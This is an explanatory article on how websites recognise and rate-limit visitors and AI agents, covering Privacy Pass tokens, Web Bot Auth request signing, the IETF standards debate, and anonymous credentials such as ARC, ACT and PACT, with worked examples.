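
### Deployment and the effect on CAPTCHAs

On launch day, Tatoris and Guerreiro, whose company had helped develop the system, predicted that the tokens would eliminate "nearly 100%" of CAPTCHAs for people on supported devices. Cloudflare's current documentation, *Privacy Pass*, makes the weaker claim that the tokens are one of several signals that Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, uses to decide whether to challenge a visitor.

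A fall in CAPTCHAs would also be hard to attribute to the tokens, because Cloudflare stopped issuing CAPTCHAs altogether for separate reasons. That change benefited people without an Apple device too.

At the peak reported in the 2018 paper, people worldwide redeemed 2,000 tokens a second, 200 of them over Tor. In principle, 30 tokens reduce an honest user's challenges by a factor of 30. Davidson and colleagues did not expect the total number of challenges to fall that far, because many go to scrapers that never try to solve them. Their figures show that the system worked at scale, but not how many fewer challenges the average person saw.

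Privacy Pass is also used beyond CAPTCHAs. Apple uses it to control access to Private Relay, which hides people's network addresses, and to Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests on Apple's servers. The search company Kagi uses it to let subscribers search without their queries being linked to their accounts. Mozilla thinks these deployments succeed partly because a few parties agreed in advance on who would issue and accept tokens, which sites and issuers on the open web have not done.

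### Private browsing on a device the maker controls

The main objection to Private Access Tokens, which Mozilla raises, is that the device has to stay under its manufacturer's control. Blinding the token protects privacy but does not remove this requirement, which weakens users' control over their devices. Someone who runs a modified operating system gets no token, even if she is willing to be identified.

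Privacy Pass itself does not require this kind of check. Cloudflare's later browser extension, Silk, lets users edit the list of attesters, one of which requires only a Turnstile challenge and offers the same blinding on any computer that can run the extension. The loss of control comes from Apple's choice of what to check. However, Mozilla doubts that Apple's system could be opened to other kinds of evidence. The system depends on users being able to trust the attester and issuer not to collude, which they could not do if anyone could take either role.

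HTTP Toolkit's *Apple already shipped attestation on the web, and we barely noticed*, written during the 2023 dispute over Google's proposal, makes the same objection but considers Apple's version less dangerous. Safari had about 20% of the browser market, so a site that turned away everyone without a token would lose most of its visitors. Apple also had little power to tighten its rules, because people who failed the check would only see more CAPTCHAs. Browsers built on Google's Chromium had more than 70% of the market. If they had adopted attestation too, about 90% of visitors might have been able to supply it, and a site that turned away the rest would have lost only about 10% of its visitors.

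This reply is persuasive about outright bans, at least while the shares stay roughly as they were, but it is weaker on unequal treatment. HTTP Toolkit goes too far in saying that nobody can treat visitors without tokens differently, since the system exists to spare token holders a CAPTCHA. The fallback may also get worse. CAPTCHAs no longer stop bots, so sites have a reason to replace them with something harder or more intrusive, which would mostly burden people without an approved device.

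An issuer could reduce the inequality by accepting more kinds of attester, and Davidson and colleagues recommend this in the 2024 architecture for sites open to the public. They also acknowledge that if an issuer accepts either a genuine device or a solved CAPTCHA, a site cannot tell which one a token represents. A bot will choose whichever is easier to fake, so a token is no stronger evidence than the weaker check.

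### No feedback about mistakes

Wiser and colleagues preferred Google's own design, Web Environment Integrity, because fully masked tokens give an attester no feedback from websites. If a scalper finds a way to make fake iPhones pass Apple's check, the ticket seller may later discover that an order was fraudulent, but it cannot tell Apple which device was responsible. If the check wrongly refuses an honest customer, the seller sees only a visitor without a token.

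Attackers keep adapting, so attesters need evidence of their own failures. But a report that lets the attester identify the device also lets it learn which sites that device has visited. Google had not resolved this conflict when it abandoned its proposal. Mozilla suggests collecting encrypted statistics on each source of tokens, which would show which sources are unreliable without exposing individual visits.

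Because a token doesn't show which attester checked the visitor, a site has to distrust every token from an issuer if attackers defeat any one of its attesters. Cloudflare wonders whether issuers will respond by working with only one attester each. That would keep the failure from affecting tokens backed by other attesters, but each token would then reveal which kind of check the visitor had passed.

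### Why it is hard to revoke a token

An issuer has similar difficulty cancelling tokens, because it saw only their blinded versions and so has no list of serial numbers to block. If Apple discovers that a phone belongs to a scalper, it can refuse further requests from that phone, but it can't identify the tokens the phone has already collected.

The issuer can retire its signing key, but that cancels everyone's unspent tokens. It could use a different key for each small group of users and retire only one, but then every spent token would show which group its owner belonged to. Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2018 that issuers replace their keys every three or four days and keep no more than two or three in use at a time. Tokens would then expire quickly, and many users would still share each key.

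Short lifetimes also limit stockpiling. Tokens are not tied to the person who collected them, so a scalper could gather them from many devices and spend them all from one. Cloudflare would sign at most 100 tokens for each solved CAPTCHA, so stockpiling a million required at least 10,000 solutions. A site can prevent stockpiling by sending a fresh random challenge that the browser must include in its token request. The browser then has to obtain the token during the visit, which brings back the timing clue that collecting tokens in advance would avoid.

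A site also can't easily reduce one visitor's allowance after bad behaviour, because it can't tell which of the remaining tokens belong to that visitor. Newer credentials address this with a hidden counter that the site can raise or lower.

### How the choice of issuers affects anonymity

A token's owner is anonymous only among the people who could have presented the same token. If a site accepts many issuers, it can shrink that group by asking each visitor for a token from every issuer. Each answer is yes or no, so *n* issuers can divide visitors into as many as 2^n groups. The following figures are for a hypothetical site with a million visitors and answers that split them evenly.

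| Issuers the site asks about | Possible groups | Average visitors in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 31,250 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1 |

If a site can request tokens from twenty issuers, the pattern of which ones a browser can supply could identify a user almost as well as a name, even though each token is perfectly blinded. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood therefore advise browsers to limit how many issuers they use, both at each site and overall.

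A short list of accepted issuers has its own risks for anonymity. If the only accepted issuer has few users, or has just changed its key, each token holder is hidden among only a few others. An issuer could also add information to its tokens. The basic types only show whether a token is valid, but the IETF's *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026), a draft from May, describes tokens that carry more. With a single extra bit, an issuer could single out one person by setting it to 1 for them and 0 for everyone else.

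Privacy is therefore best protected when there are only a few issuers, each with a very large number of users. This also concentrates power in those issuers, because someone whose device or software fails all of their attesters' checks cannot get a token that sites will accept.

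## Web Bot Auth: agents that sign their requests

With Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes the public key on the web, and has the agent sign its requests with the private key. This requires no issuer or approved device. The signatures let sites recognise the agent when it returns, so the agent does not have the anonymity that Privacy Pass protects.

Meunier, a Cloudflare engineer, introduced the first two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group on 14 May 2025 (Meunier, 2025), and Cloudflare published the proposal the next day. Both drafts build on RFC 9421, a 2024 IETF standard for signing web messages.

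### The trouble with user-agent strings and address lists

Any client can forge its user-agent string, the line of text in which it describes itself to a site. An honest agent may also have to present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly, even if it would otherwise identify itself as an agent.

Many sites therefore check the network address as well, using lists that the operators publish. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why these lists are unreliable. An agent's operator often rents servers from a cloud company, which publishes their addresses as its own. The operator then publishes the same addresses, but little ties them to the operator, and they may later pass to another customer. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation. The operator could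 also agree on a password with each site, which works for a few partners but not for the whole web.

Mark Nottingham, also of Cloudflare, described the same weaknesses at an IETF meeting in July 2025. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), he added that reverse DNS, in which a site looks up the name registered for an IP address, has operational problems.

### One signed request

Suppose the fan uses a cloud agent from a company whose web address is helper.example. At 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, the agent orders two tickets.

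1. Before the sale, the company creates its keys. It lists the public key in a directory, a small file at a path that is the same on every domain.
2. The agent writes the order and signs selected parts of the request.
3. The seller, or the content delivery network that receives the seller's traffic, fetches the directory unless it already has a recent copy. It finds the right key, checks the signature and confirms that the signature has not expired.
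4. The seller applies its own policy, which might be to accept the order, limit the agent's requests, or refuse them.

In shortened form, the request looks like this:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://helper.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796119200; expires=1796119260;
    keyid="k7Qx..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
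Signature: sig=:Zm9y...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the directory's address. The Signature-Input line lists what the agent signed: the seller's domain, the type of request, the path and the directory's address. The two long numbers are the signature's creation and expiry times in seconds, 60 seconds apart. The "keyid" is a fingerprint of the public key, which the seller uses to find that key in the directory. The seller assembles the same values and checks the signature against them, so the check fails if anyone changed a value on the way.

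The protocol requires an agent to sign the site's domain, but signing the path is optional. If the agent signed only the domain, a dishonest intermediary that saw the request could attach the signature to any other request to the seller until the signature expired. If the agent also signed the path and the type of request, the intermediary could reuse the signature only on other orders. The number of tickets is in the body of the request, which the signature covers only if the agent includes a fingerprint of the body. Without the fingerprint, the intermediary could change an order for two tickets into an order for four.

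Short signature lifetimes reduce this risk. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether it has received a signature before.

The seller also has to match each key with the address that published it. Suppose a scalper publishes a key on his own domain and sends an ordinary request, so the seller stores the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but names helper.example as the address. If the seller searched its stored keys by fingerprint alone, it would find the scalper's key, accept the signature and credit the request to the company. The company could not detect or stop this, because the seller would never have fetched the company's directory. The draft therefore tells sites to look up the address and the key together.

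If someone steals the private key, the company can revoke it under the protocol only by removing the public key from its directory. Sites keep accepting the stolen key until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's sample directory.

### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

Several of the largest agent operators now sign at least some of their traffic.

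| Operator | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from its ChatGPT agent |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent; Google calls this experimental |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents; as of September, one key covered the whole service |
| Meta | A small number of requests from its Muse assistant and one of its crawlers |

Meta's Muse agent began signing requests around 12 October. Meta did not announce the change, but Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, noticed the signatures. Muse had not previously identified itself, which made it hard for shops to tell it from impostors. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Segura says that so few requests are signed that sites still need fingerprinting to find the rest. Google likewise advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and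 reverse DNS by default and to use signatures as a supplement.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its whole network, and DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for the protocol. Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build their agent payment schemes on it.

In August 2025, Cloudflare created a separate category called signed agents for agents that people direct. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the platform running the agent signs the requests, not the person using it. A valid signature is not enough to get into the category, because the platform must also comply with Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* points out that operators have to apply and send enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes them from the list if their traffic goes quiet.

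### The working group's documents

Web Bot Auth is in daily use, but it is not yet a standard. The IETF formed a working group on 23 October 2025, according to *WG Action* (2025), a notice from the IESG, the committee that oversees the IETF's technical work. The group's charter, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers search and archive crawlers, AI training crawlers and agents that act for people. It set deadlines of April 2026 for technical specifications and August for operational guidance, which was to address the effects on the web's openness. The group missed them all, adopting its first document only on 1 September 2026. That document, Meunier and Major's draft, expires in March 2027 unless they revise it.

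Some of the delay came from a dispute about the work's purpose. At the November 2025 meeting, several participants asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

Nottingham published a draft on use cases on 17 January 2026, according to *IETF Web Bot Auth*, a profile of the group. Meunier and Major list eight uses that the group has discussed and what each requires. For six of them, a site only has to recognise the address where an agent publishes its keys. It can then limit the agent's requests, set rules for it, show it different content, group its visits in the logs, connect it with past behaviour, or recognise it after a change of network address. The other two uses depend on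 the domain name. A site's robots.txt file, which asks named crawlers to stay away from certain pages, is useful only if the site can match a visitor to a name. Extra information in a request is only as credible as the party that supplies it.

In July 2026, the group set aside 40 minutes to discuss signed requests and 40 to discuss an anonymous alternative by Rescorla and Barnes, according to the IETF's agenda (2026).

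### The registry format

A site can check a signature from an unfamiliar agent, but its owner may still want to know which agents exist and what they do. On 30 October 2025 Cloudflare proposed, with Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a format for registries that list the addresses of key directories. Whoever maintains a registry decides which directories to include but cannot substitute a false key, because sites still fetch the keys from each agent's operator.

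A newer version, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), defines a card on which an operator lists its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The operator writes the card, so a site can't take the stated purpose as fact, but it can check the stated rate against its logs. If a crawler's card lists one request a second and the logs show fifty, the site has a clear reason to slow the crawler down or block it.

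### The case for signing

No manufacturer or platform has to approve a key before someone can use it. The hobbyist who compiled her own browser could not have obtained a token under Web Environment Integrity, but she can sign requests from any computer and operating system. She needs a secure web address for the public key but doesn't have to buy a block of network addresses. Nottingham told the July 2025 meeting that the group's work should not make it harder to introduce new bots, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF*.

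Signing requests also benefits honest agents. Slides on Google's reCAPTCHA that the IETF published for the same meeting describe agents as "guilty by association", because much of the work of defending against abuse goes into detecting automation of any kind. A site that wants an agent's business can exempt it from these defences once it can reliably recognise the agent. A signature also protects the agent's reputation, since a scraper can copy the agent's user-agent string but cannot sign with the agent's key.

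However, these benefits depend on sites recognizing the signer. The hobbyist can sign her requests correctly and still be unknown to every site she visits. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies' agents, compares the signature to a passport and says it is only as useful as the number of parties that accept it. One agent on a laptop may also never send enough traffic to meet Cloudflare's threshold.

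### EFF's objection

In June 2026 EFF called the group's work a threat to the open web (Noble, 2026, *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*). EFF accepts that AI bots can overload sites and supports the group's aim of protecting those sites. It objects to reliable identification because this would let a site block anyone it likes, including competitors, dissidents and people who have not paid. If sites admitted only crawlers on an approved list, they could charge for a place on it. EFF expects that researchers, archivists and startups could not afford the fees and would lose access.

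Some evidence supports the concern about charging. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme and began a private test of a system that lets sites charge crawlers. Rijo observes that a site has to identify a crawler before charging it.

Supporters of the protocol have made two arguments that answer EFF, though neither was a reply to it. Sites already try to identify bots, as Nottingham pointed out in 2025, and many block all automation because they cannot tell one kind from another. Meunier told the November 2025 meeting that he also wanted bots to get fair access. If a library site would welcome the Internet Archive's crawler but blocks all bots, a signature could let the crawler back in, and abandoning the protocol would keep it blocked.

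This argument is convincing when a site wants to admit a bot but can't recognise it, and less so when the site would rather keep the bot out. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, using a bot to check what prices a shop shows anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it better prices than everyone else gets. The test works only if the shop doesn't know who is asking, so better identification can't help. Samuel Schlesinger agreed that enabling a site to block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome.

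In principle, Consumer Reports could leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, and that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But they leave that decision to each site, and widespread signing would change what a site loses by its decision. Suppose a site receives 1,000 automated visitors a day and would welcome 200 of them.

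| | Welcome visitors who sign | Welcome visitors lost if the site blocks all unsigned automation |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing begins | 0 | 200 |
| After most welcome visitors sign | 150 | 50 |

The site now has much less reason to tolerate the other 800, so the 50 welcome visitors who haven't signed are more likely to be shut out, even though their behavior hasn't changed. Gillmor feared similarly that if the contest between bots and detectors continues anyway, the overall effect of Web Bot Auth would be to give well-resourced providers a fast lane. Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to be fine and wanted the group to concentrate on independent operators with good intentions and little money.

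EFF's objection becomes much stronger if signing becomes mandatory. A bill before the US Congress, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would make people who visit websites with automated tools identify themselves and state their purpose. In *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, Bailey and Vartanian (2026) accept that AI crawlers are a real problem for newsrooms, but argue that the bill would harm journalism. They cite a 2022 Wall Street Journal investigation that used automated collection to analyse over 31,000 financial disclosures from 12,000 senior government employees. The main protection the draft leaves such investigators is the option to send unsigned requests, which a legal duty to identify themselves would remove.

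### The user and purpose behind the signature

A signature proves less than the phrase "verified agent" suggests. If the ticket seller already knows that helper.example belongs to a particular company, a signature from that address is good evidence that the company's agent sent the order. If the seller has never heard of the address, it learns only that someone who controls a key published there signed the request. A scalper can register a respectable-sounding domain, sign every order correctly, and move to a new domain when the seller blocks the first. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, so they do not try to prevent this.

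Even a well-known address doesn't show what the agent intends or who sent it. The group's charter excludes identifying the user, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions, and tracking bots' reputations. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025) distinguishes three tasks: identifying a provider (which Web Bot Auth does), identifying a user's account, and proving some attribute of a user.

If the fan and the scalper both use helper.example, their orders carry signatures from the same address. If the seller accepts 600 orders from that address, the scalper can place 500 of them and leave 100 for everyone else. Blocking the address would turn away the fans as well. Cooper asked in November 2025 whether sites care about a bot's identity itself or use it as a proxy for behaviour, and she considered it a poor proxy. The example supports her view, because the seller can learn very little about any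 one customer's behaviour from the operator's.

If a person's own agent works through a remote browser service, both can sign the request. The seller can then see that the service forwarded something the agent had signed. Even with both signatures, though, the seller can't tell whether the agent authorised the service to act for it or whether the person approved the purchase.

On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare addressed the problem of the unseen user in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (Cloudflare, 2026). According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), the company says sites should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent as if they had visited directly. Cloudflare’s customers can already use a Hashed User ID, a code for one account behind a shared agent, to act against one abusive user without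 blocking the others. With this code, the ticket seller could stop the scalper at four tickets and let the fan through.

The cap would still depend on how easily the scalper could open more accounts with the agent's operator. The fan would lose privacy if she had the same code at every site, because sites could then link her visits. Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, that will take its ideas to standards bodies, but did not name the members. Its paper mainly concerns agents that run on a company's servers, and deals separately with those on a person's machine.

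### When the operator is one person

A company's address reveals little about the people who use its agent. If helper.example has a million users, a signature from that address doesn't show which of them is the fan. But suppose another fan, Alice, runs her own agent and publishes its key at agent.alice.example. Her agent shows that address to the ticket seller, a clinic and a job board. The address contains her first name, and the three sites could combine their logs into a record of her visits without cookies or a login.

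Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular person exposes personal information and allows tracking, and suggest that keys represent a role, a company or an automated service instead. This works for a news organisation's crawler but doesn't help Alice much, because her agent would still have only one user, even with a neutral name, and any site that learned who she is could tell the others.

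She has other options, but each has a drawback.

- She can replace her key often, but sites recognise the address, which stays the same.
- She can use a new address for each site, but she then arrives everywhere as a stranger and loses the benefit of being recognised.
- She can keep her key with a hosting service, an arrangement that Singh (2026) takes up in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*. That could keep her own domain out of the request, but if the service gave her a separate address, sites could still use it to link her visits.
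- She can leave her requests unsigned, and sites may treat her agent as an ordinary bot.

To keep her requests from being traced to her, she would have to share an address and key with many other people, and someone would have to run that service. She would then depend on an operator, which she had avoided by running her own agent.

The question of how to identify agents came up repeatedly at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of two other groups, one working on delegated access and the other on identities for software. Participants discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. The same scheme affects companies and individuals so differently partly because the company's address identifies a product that many people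 use, while Alice's identifies a single copy, and therefore her.

Flanagan sees good reasons to identify an agent. If it overspends or buys something its user had forbidden, people need to know who was involved and what authority each had. But she argues that different purposes require different information, and that some may not require the agent's identity at all. She worries most that services could connect one person's activities across different parts of life. An agent's requests may also reveal more than ordinary browsing does. In her example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

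When Alice's agent orders a ticket, signing the request reveals little extra about her, because she probably gives the seller her name and card number anyway. She loses more privacy when her agent reads about an illness or looks for work on sites that don't require a login. A person with an ordinary browser can visit those pages without giving a name, although fingerprinting may still track her. If the sites began to require signatures from automated visitors, Alice would have to identify her agent or do the reading herself. That would be a particular burden if, like some of the people Flanagan has in mind, she used an agent because a disability made websites hard to navigate.

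## Anonymous credentials that limit agents without naming them

Alice runs her own agent and wants the ticket seller to admit it without leaving a trail that the clinic and the job board could follow. The seller wants to stop any one buyer from placing five hundred orders. An anonymous credential could satisfy both. It proves that its holder belongs to an approved group without revealing which member, and it can limit how often the holder uses it. The cryptography works the same way on any browser or operating system.

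In April 2026 Cloudflare argued that such a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. It called this the "rate limit trilemma". A system is accountable if visitors who misbehave can't escape the consequences by coming back as someone new.

| Combination | Cloudflare's example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | The web by default | A blocked visitor opens a new account and carries on |
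| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | The visitor has to register, and a third party sees where they go |
| Anonymous and accountable | Nothing in wide use | Someone has to write the rules and enforce them |

Cloudflare also considers decentralisation mandatory on the open web, so a strict trilemma would force a choice between anonymity and accountability. But the company describes a tension without proving that the three are incompatible, and its engineers are working on designs that aim for some of each.

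### Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials

Privacy Pass tokens let a site count visits without recognising visitors. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives three reasons why these tokens suit agents poorly. Issuing one RSA token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, so an allowance of 1,000 requests takes about 500 kilobytes. A client can't safely show the same token at two sites, because the sites could match the token and link the visits. And nobody can cancel one user's remaining tokens.

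Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) fix the first two problems. The issuer signs a single credential, and the client derives up to N separate uses from it for each site. In simplified form, the credential contains a secret number *m*, which the issuer certifies without seeing it. The client uses each number *i* from 1 to N once per site, and each time it sends a tag:

tag = g^(1/(m + i))

The base *g* comes from the site's name. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the tag from a certified secret, and the site rejects any tag it has already received.

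This example uses the arithmetic modulo 23 from the Privacy Pass example, with exponents modulo 11. Alice's secret is 4, the ticket seller's base is 2 and the clinic's base is 4. For *i* = 1, the exponent is 1/5, which is 9 because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

| Number used | Exponent | Tag at the ticket seller | Tag at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2^9 = 512, leaves 6 | 13 |
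| 2 | 2 | 2^2 = 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2^8 = 256, leaves 3 | 9 |

If the limit is three, a fourth request to the seller has to reuse a number, so the tag 6, 4 or 3 appears a second time. The seller then refuses the request without finding out who sent it. With realistically large numbers, nobody could tell that two tags came from the same secret, or connect the seller's tags with the clinic's. An agent can also open twenty pages at once, because no use has to wait for another.

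Cloudflare timed its own implementations. The table shows the server's total work, both issuing and checking, for a client that makes all 1,000 of its permitted requests.

| Scheme | Issuing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass, tokens that only the issuer can check | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms |
| ARC | 1.35 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms |
| Privacy Pass, RSA tokens that any site can check | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2,727 ms |

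Issuing is about 70 times faster with ARC than with the first kind of token, but checking is so much slower that the total server time for a full allowance of 1,000 requests is nearly five times higher. Many clients never use up their allowance, though, and by the same figures ARC takes less server time whenever a client makes fewer than about 140 requests.

A scalper who holds an ARC credential can make N requests at every site that accepts it, whatever he does with the first request. The issuer and the site also need the same private key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites behind Cloudflare. In terms of the trilemma, ARC is therefore anonymous, accountable only up to its cap, and not decentralised. The Privacy Pass working group has adopted ARC, according to the IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*.

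### Anonymous Credit Tokens

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a site change a client's allowance with each request. Each credential holds a serial number and a balance. The client spends the whole credential on a request, and the site returns a new one with a different serial number and an adjusted balance.

ACT hides the balance from the site. Otherwise, the site could give Alice 7,341 credits and recognise her by that figure the next time. The site can still subtract from the hidden balance because the arithmetic works on disguised numbers. The client only has to prove that its balance covers the charge.

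The proof uses the binary digits of the remaining balance. Suppose Alice has 12 credits and the site charges 5, leaving 7, or 0111 in binary. Her agent commits to four hidden digits, then proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they form the remaining balance. If Alice had only 3 credits, the balance would be −2. Her agent could not produce a valid proof, because the four digits cannot form a negative number.

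A site might deduct 1 credit for an ordinary page and 5 for a failed login, and return credits to visitors who behave well. It can cut a visitor off by keeping the spent credential and returning nothing. This lets the site hold visitors accountable without knowing who they are.

ACT is slower because an agent has to finish one request before it can start the next, and each use sends 1,867 bytes, compared with 288 for ARC. Cloudflare looked at a lighter option, which pairs ARC with an ordinary token that the client gets back after each acceptable request. The client still has to wait between requests, and losing the token cuts it off everywhere at once. The site also has to judge the client on a single request, although an attack may show up only over many. Cloudflare prefers to use a one-time ARC credential for entry and ACT from then on.

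A dishonest operator can identify visitors even when their balances are hidden. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, describe an operator that gives every visitor a different balance, then requests one credit at a time until the visitor has none left. The number of credits spent reveals the balance, which identifies the visitor. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want each browser to limit how often it answers these requests during one visit.

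For cloud agents, these credentials could fill the gap that signed requests leave. The fan and the scalper both log in to helper.example, and the company lets each account obtain a limited allowance. The ticket seller can then stop the scalper's credential without affecting the fan's, and no code tracks either of them from site to site. If the company is too generous with allowances, issuers can stop trusting it. But ACT needs a shared private key, as ARC does, so someone has to connect sites and vouching parties that have no prior arrangement. ACT was also at an earlier stage in the standards process, as Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) published their February draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, as individuals.

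### Anonymous Bot Authentication, step by step

Rescorla and Barnes avoid the shared key by making each site its own issuer. An outside attester vouches for the bot, and the bot presents that evidence to the site without revealing which bot it is. In their April 2026 draft, Alice's agent would reach the ticket seller as follows.

1. Alice registers with an attester. It might require a domain name, a registered company or a payment of $100, and its policy is public. The attester gives her agent a signed attestation that works at any number of sites.
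2. On the agent's first visit, the seller asks for a credential. The agent sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid attestation from an attester the seller accepts, along with a marker.
3. The seller checks the proof, makes sure it has not seen the marker before, and issues an ARC credential with a limit of its own choosing.
4. The agent attaches one use of that credential to each request until it reaches the limit.

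The proof in the second step covers a longer calculation than the proofs in ARC. Checking an attestation means verifying a signature over a document, and the proof system, Longfellow, breaks that check into a long series of elementary operations. The agent proves that it carried out all of them correctly without revealing the document. Because this takes a lot of computation, the agent does it once and then switches to ARC.

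The marker prevents reuse because the agent has to compute it from a secret in the attestation, the seller's domain name and the current time window, and the proof also shows that the agent did this correctly. If Alice's agent asks the seller for a second credential in the same window, the proof looks different but the marker is the same, so the seller refuses. The marker is different at the clinic, and it changes at the seller in the next window. Direct Anonymous Attestation used a similar tag for each site, but that tag stayed the same across visits. With one credential per window and 100 requests per credential, a daily window limits Alice to 100 requests a day.

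Rescorla and Barnes are frank about what a site gives up.

| With this scheme, a site can | It cannot |
|---|---|
| Cap the requests of a single bot | Ban or favour a particular bot |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as being a nonprofit or paying for access | Audit what a particular bot has done |
| Tell bots from people, if attesters keep them apart, and show them different content | Build up a reputation for a particular bot |
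| Recognise an approved bot on a shared or changing network address | Link a bot's visits to each other |

The scheme also can't authenticate outside services that work for the site. Most of these losses are deliberate, meant to make it hard for sites to discriminate among bots.

Alice gains the most from anonymous credentials. Signed requests made her show an address that only she used, whereas a credential shows only that she is one of those her attester has approved. The library that wanted to let in only the Internet Archive's crawler loses out, because it can no longer tell which bot is which. A shop couldn't single out Consumer Reports' price checker, but it could still show every bot a different price from the one people see.

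A site could regain some of its old power by accepting many attesters with narrow policies. An attestation from an attester with only one member identifies that member. Rescorla and Barnes warn that finer distinctions reduce privacy and are less practical. They hope sites will settle on a few common policies, so that a bot needs only a handful of attestations. A large content delivery network could also be its own attester. It could then refuse a bot outright, but not for just one customer unless that customer had a separate issuer.

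The scheme makes some abuse easier. If Alice never visits the job board and another user never visits the ticket seller, they can trade allowances and each make twice as many requests at the site they do use. If registration is cheap, one operator can register many times. In terms of the trilemma, the scheme is decentralised to the extent that sites accept different attesters, and it keeps each user anonymous among their attester's members. It provides accountability only by capping requests, and the bot can't reset the cap before the next window.

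### PACT: letting one site vouch for a visitor to another

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) extend the idea to people and their browsers. Mozilla sketched the design in May 2026 with staff from Cloudflare, Google's Chrome and others. It starts from information that many sites already have about a visitor and that an attacker would find hard to fake in bulk.

Suppose the fan subscribes to a newspaper. The newspaper acts as an Anchor, a party that vouches for people it has some reason to trust. When she logs in, her browser collects an Endorsement in the background, a token that any site can check but nobody can trace back to her. The newspaper limits how many she gets, because Endorsements are useful to other sites only if they are scarce.

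Later she visits the ticket seller in a private window, through a VPN. A Moderator manages the seller's limits, and may be the seller itself or a service that many sites share. The Moderator accepts Endorsements from the newspaper, a VPN company and an email provider. Her browser exchanges one for a Credential, which holds a hidden balance that the Moderator can raise or lower, as in ACT. If she had no suitable Endorsement, she could get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or logging in, much as she does today.

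The Moderator must not find out that she reads that newspaper, so her browser proves that one of the three accepted Anchors signed her Endorsement, without showing which. In a standard proof of this kind, the browser answers three questions, one for each Anchor's key. It picks the numbers in two of the questions in advance, which lets it fake the answers to those two.

In a small example, the browser picks 2 for the VPN company and 9 for the email provider. A hash that the browser can't control then sets the required sum of all three numbers to 4 modulo 11. The newspaper's number must be 4, because 2 + 9 + 4 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. The browser didn't choose that number, so it needs a genuine Endorsement to answer. The Moderator sees three correct answers and can't tell which one is genuine.

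AI agents can use this system in two ways. An agent can carry its user's Credentials. The user's allowance then shrinks if the agent misbehaves, and the Credentials don't reveal whether the user or the agent is browsing. This arrangement could suit an independent agent on a laptop, because neither the agent nor the laptop needs a manufacturer's approval. Alternatively, the agent's operator can run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents. Sites then decide whether to accept that Anchor, and they can treat agents differently from people if they keep the Anchors for agents separate from the Anchors for people.

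The partners describe the purpose differently. Mozilla says sites need to know only that a visitor is within a limit. When Cloudflare announced the project in June, it said the tokens would come from sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" and would prove that a human is in the loop. Mozilla's account fits the design better, since an agent with borrowed Credentials can pass the check even while its user is asleep. A site that took a Credential as proof that a human is present might treat agents that carry one as cheats.

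PACT does not rule out device checks either. A phone maker could be an Anchor and endorse only unmodified phones. Cloudflare itself warned in April that systems for proving one property can come to prove others, such as device attestation or having an Apple or Google account. The protection against this is that sites can also accept other Anchors, if they choose to.

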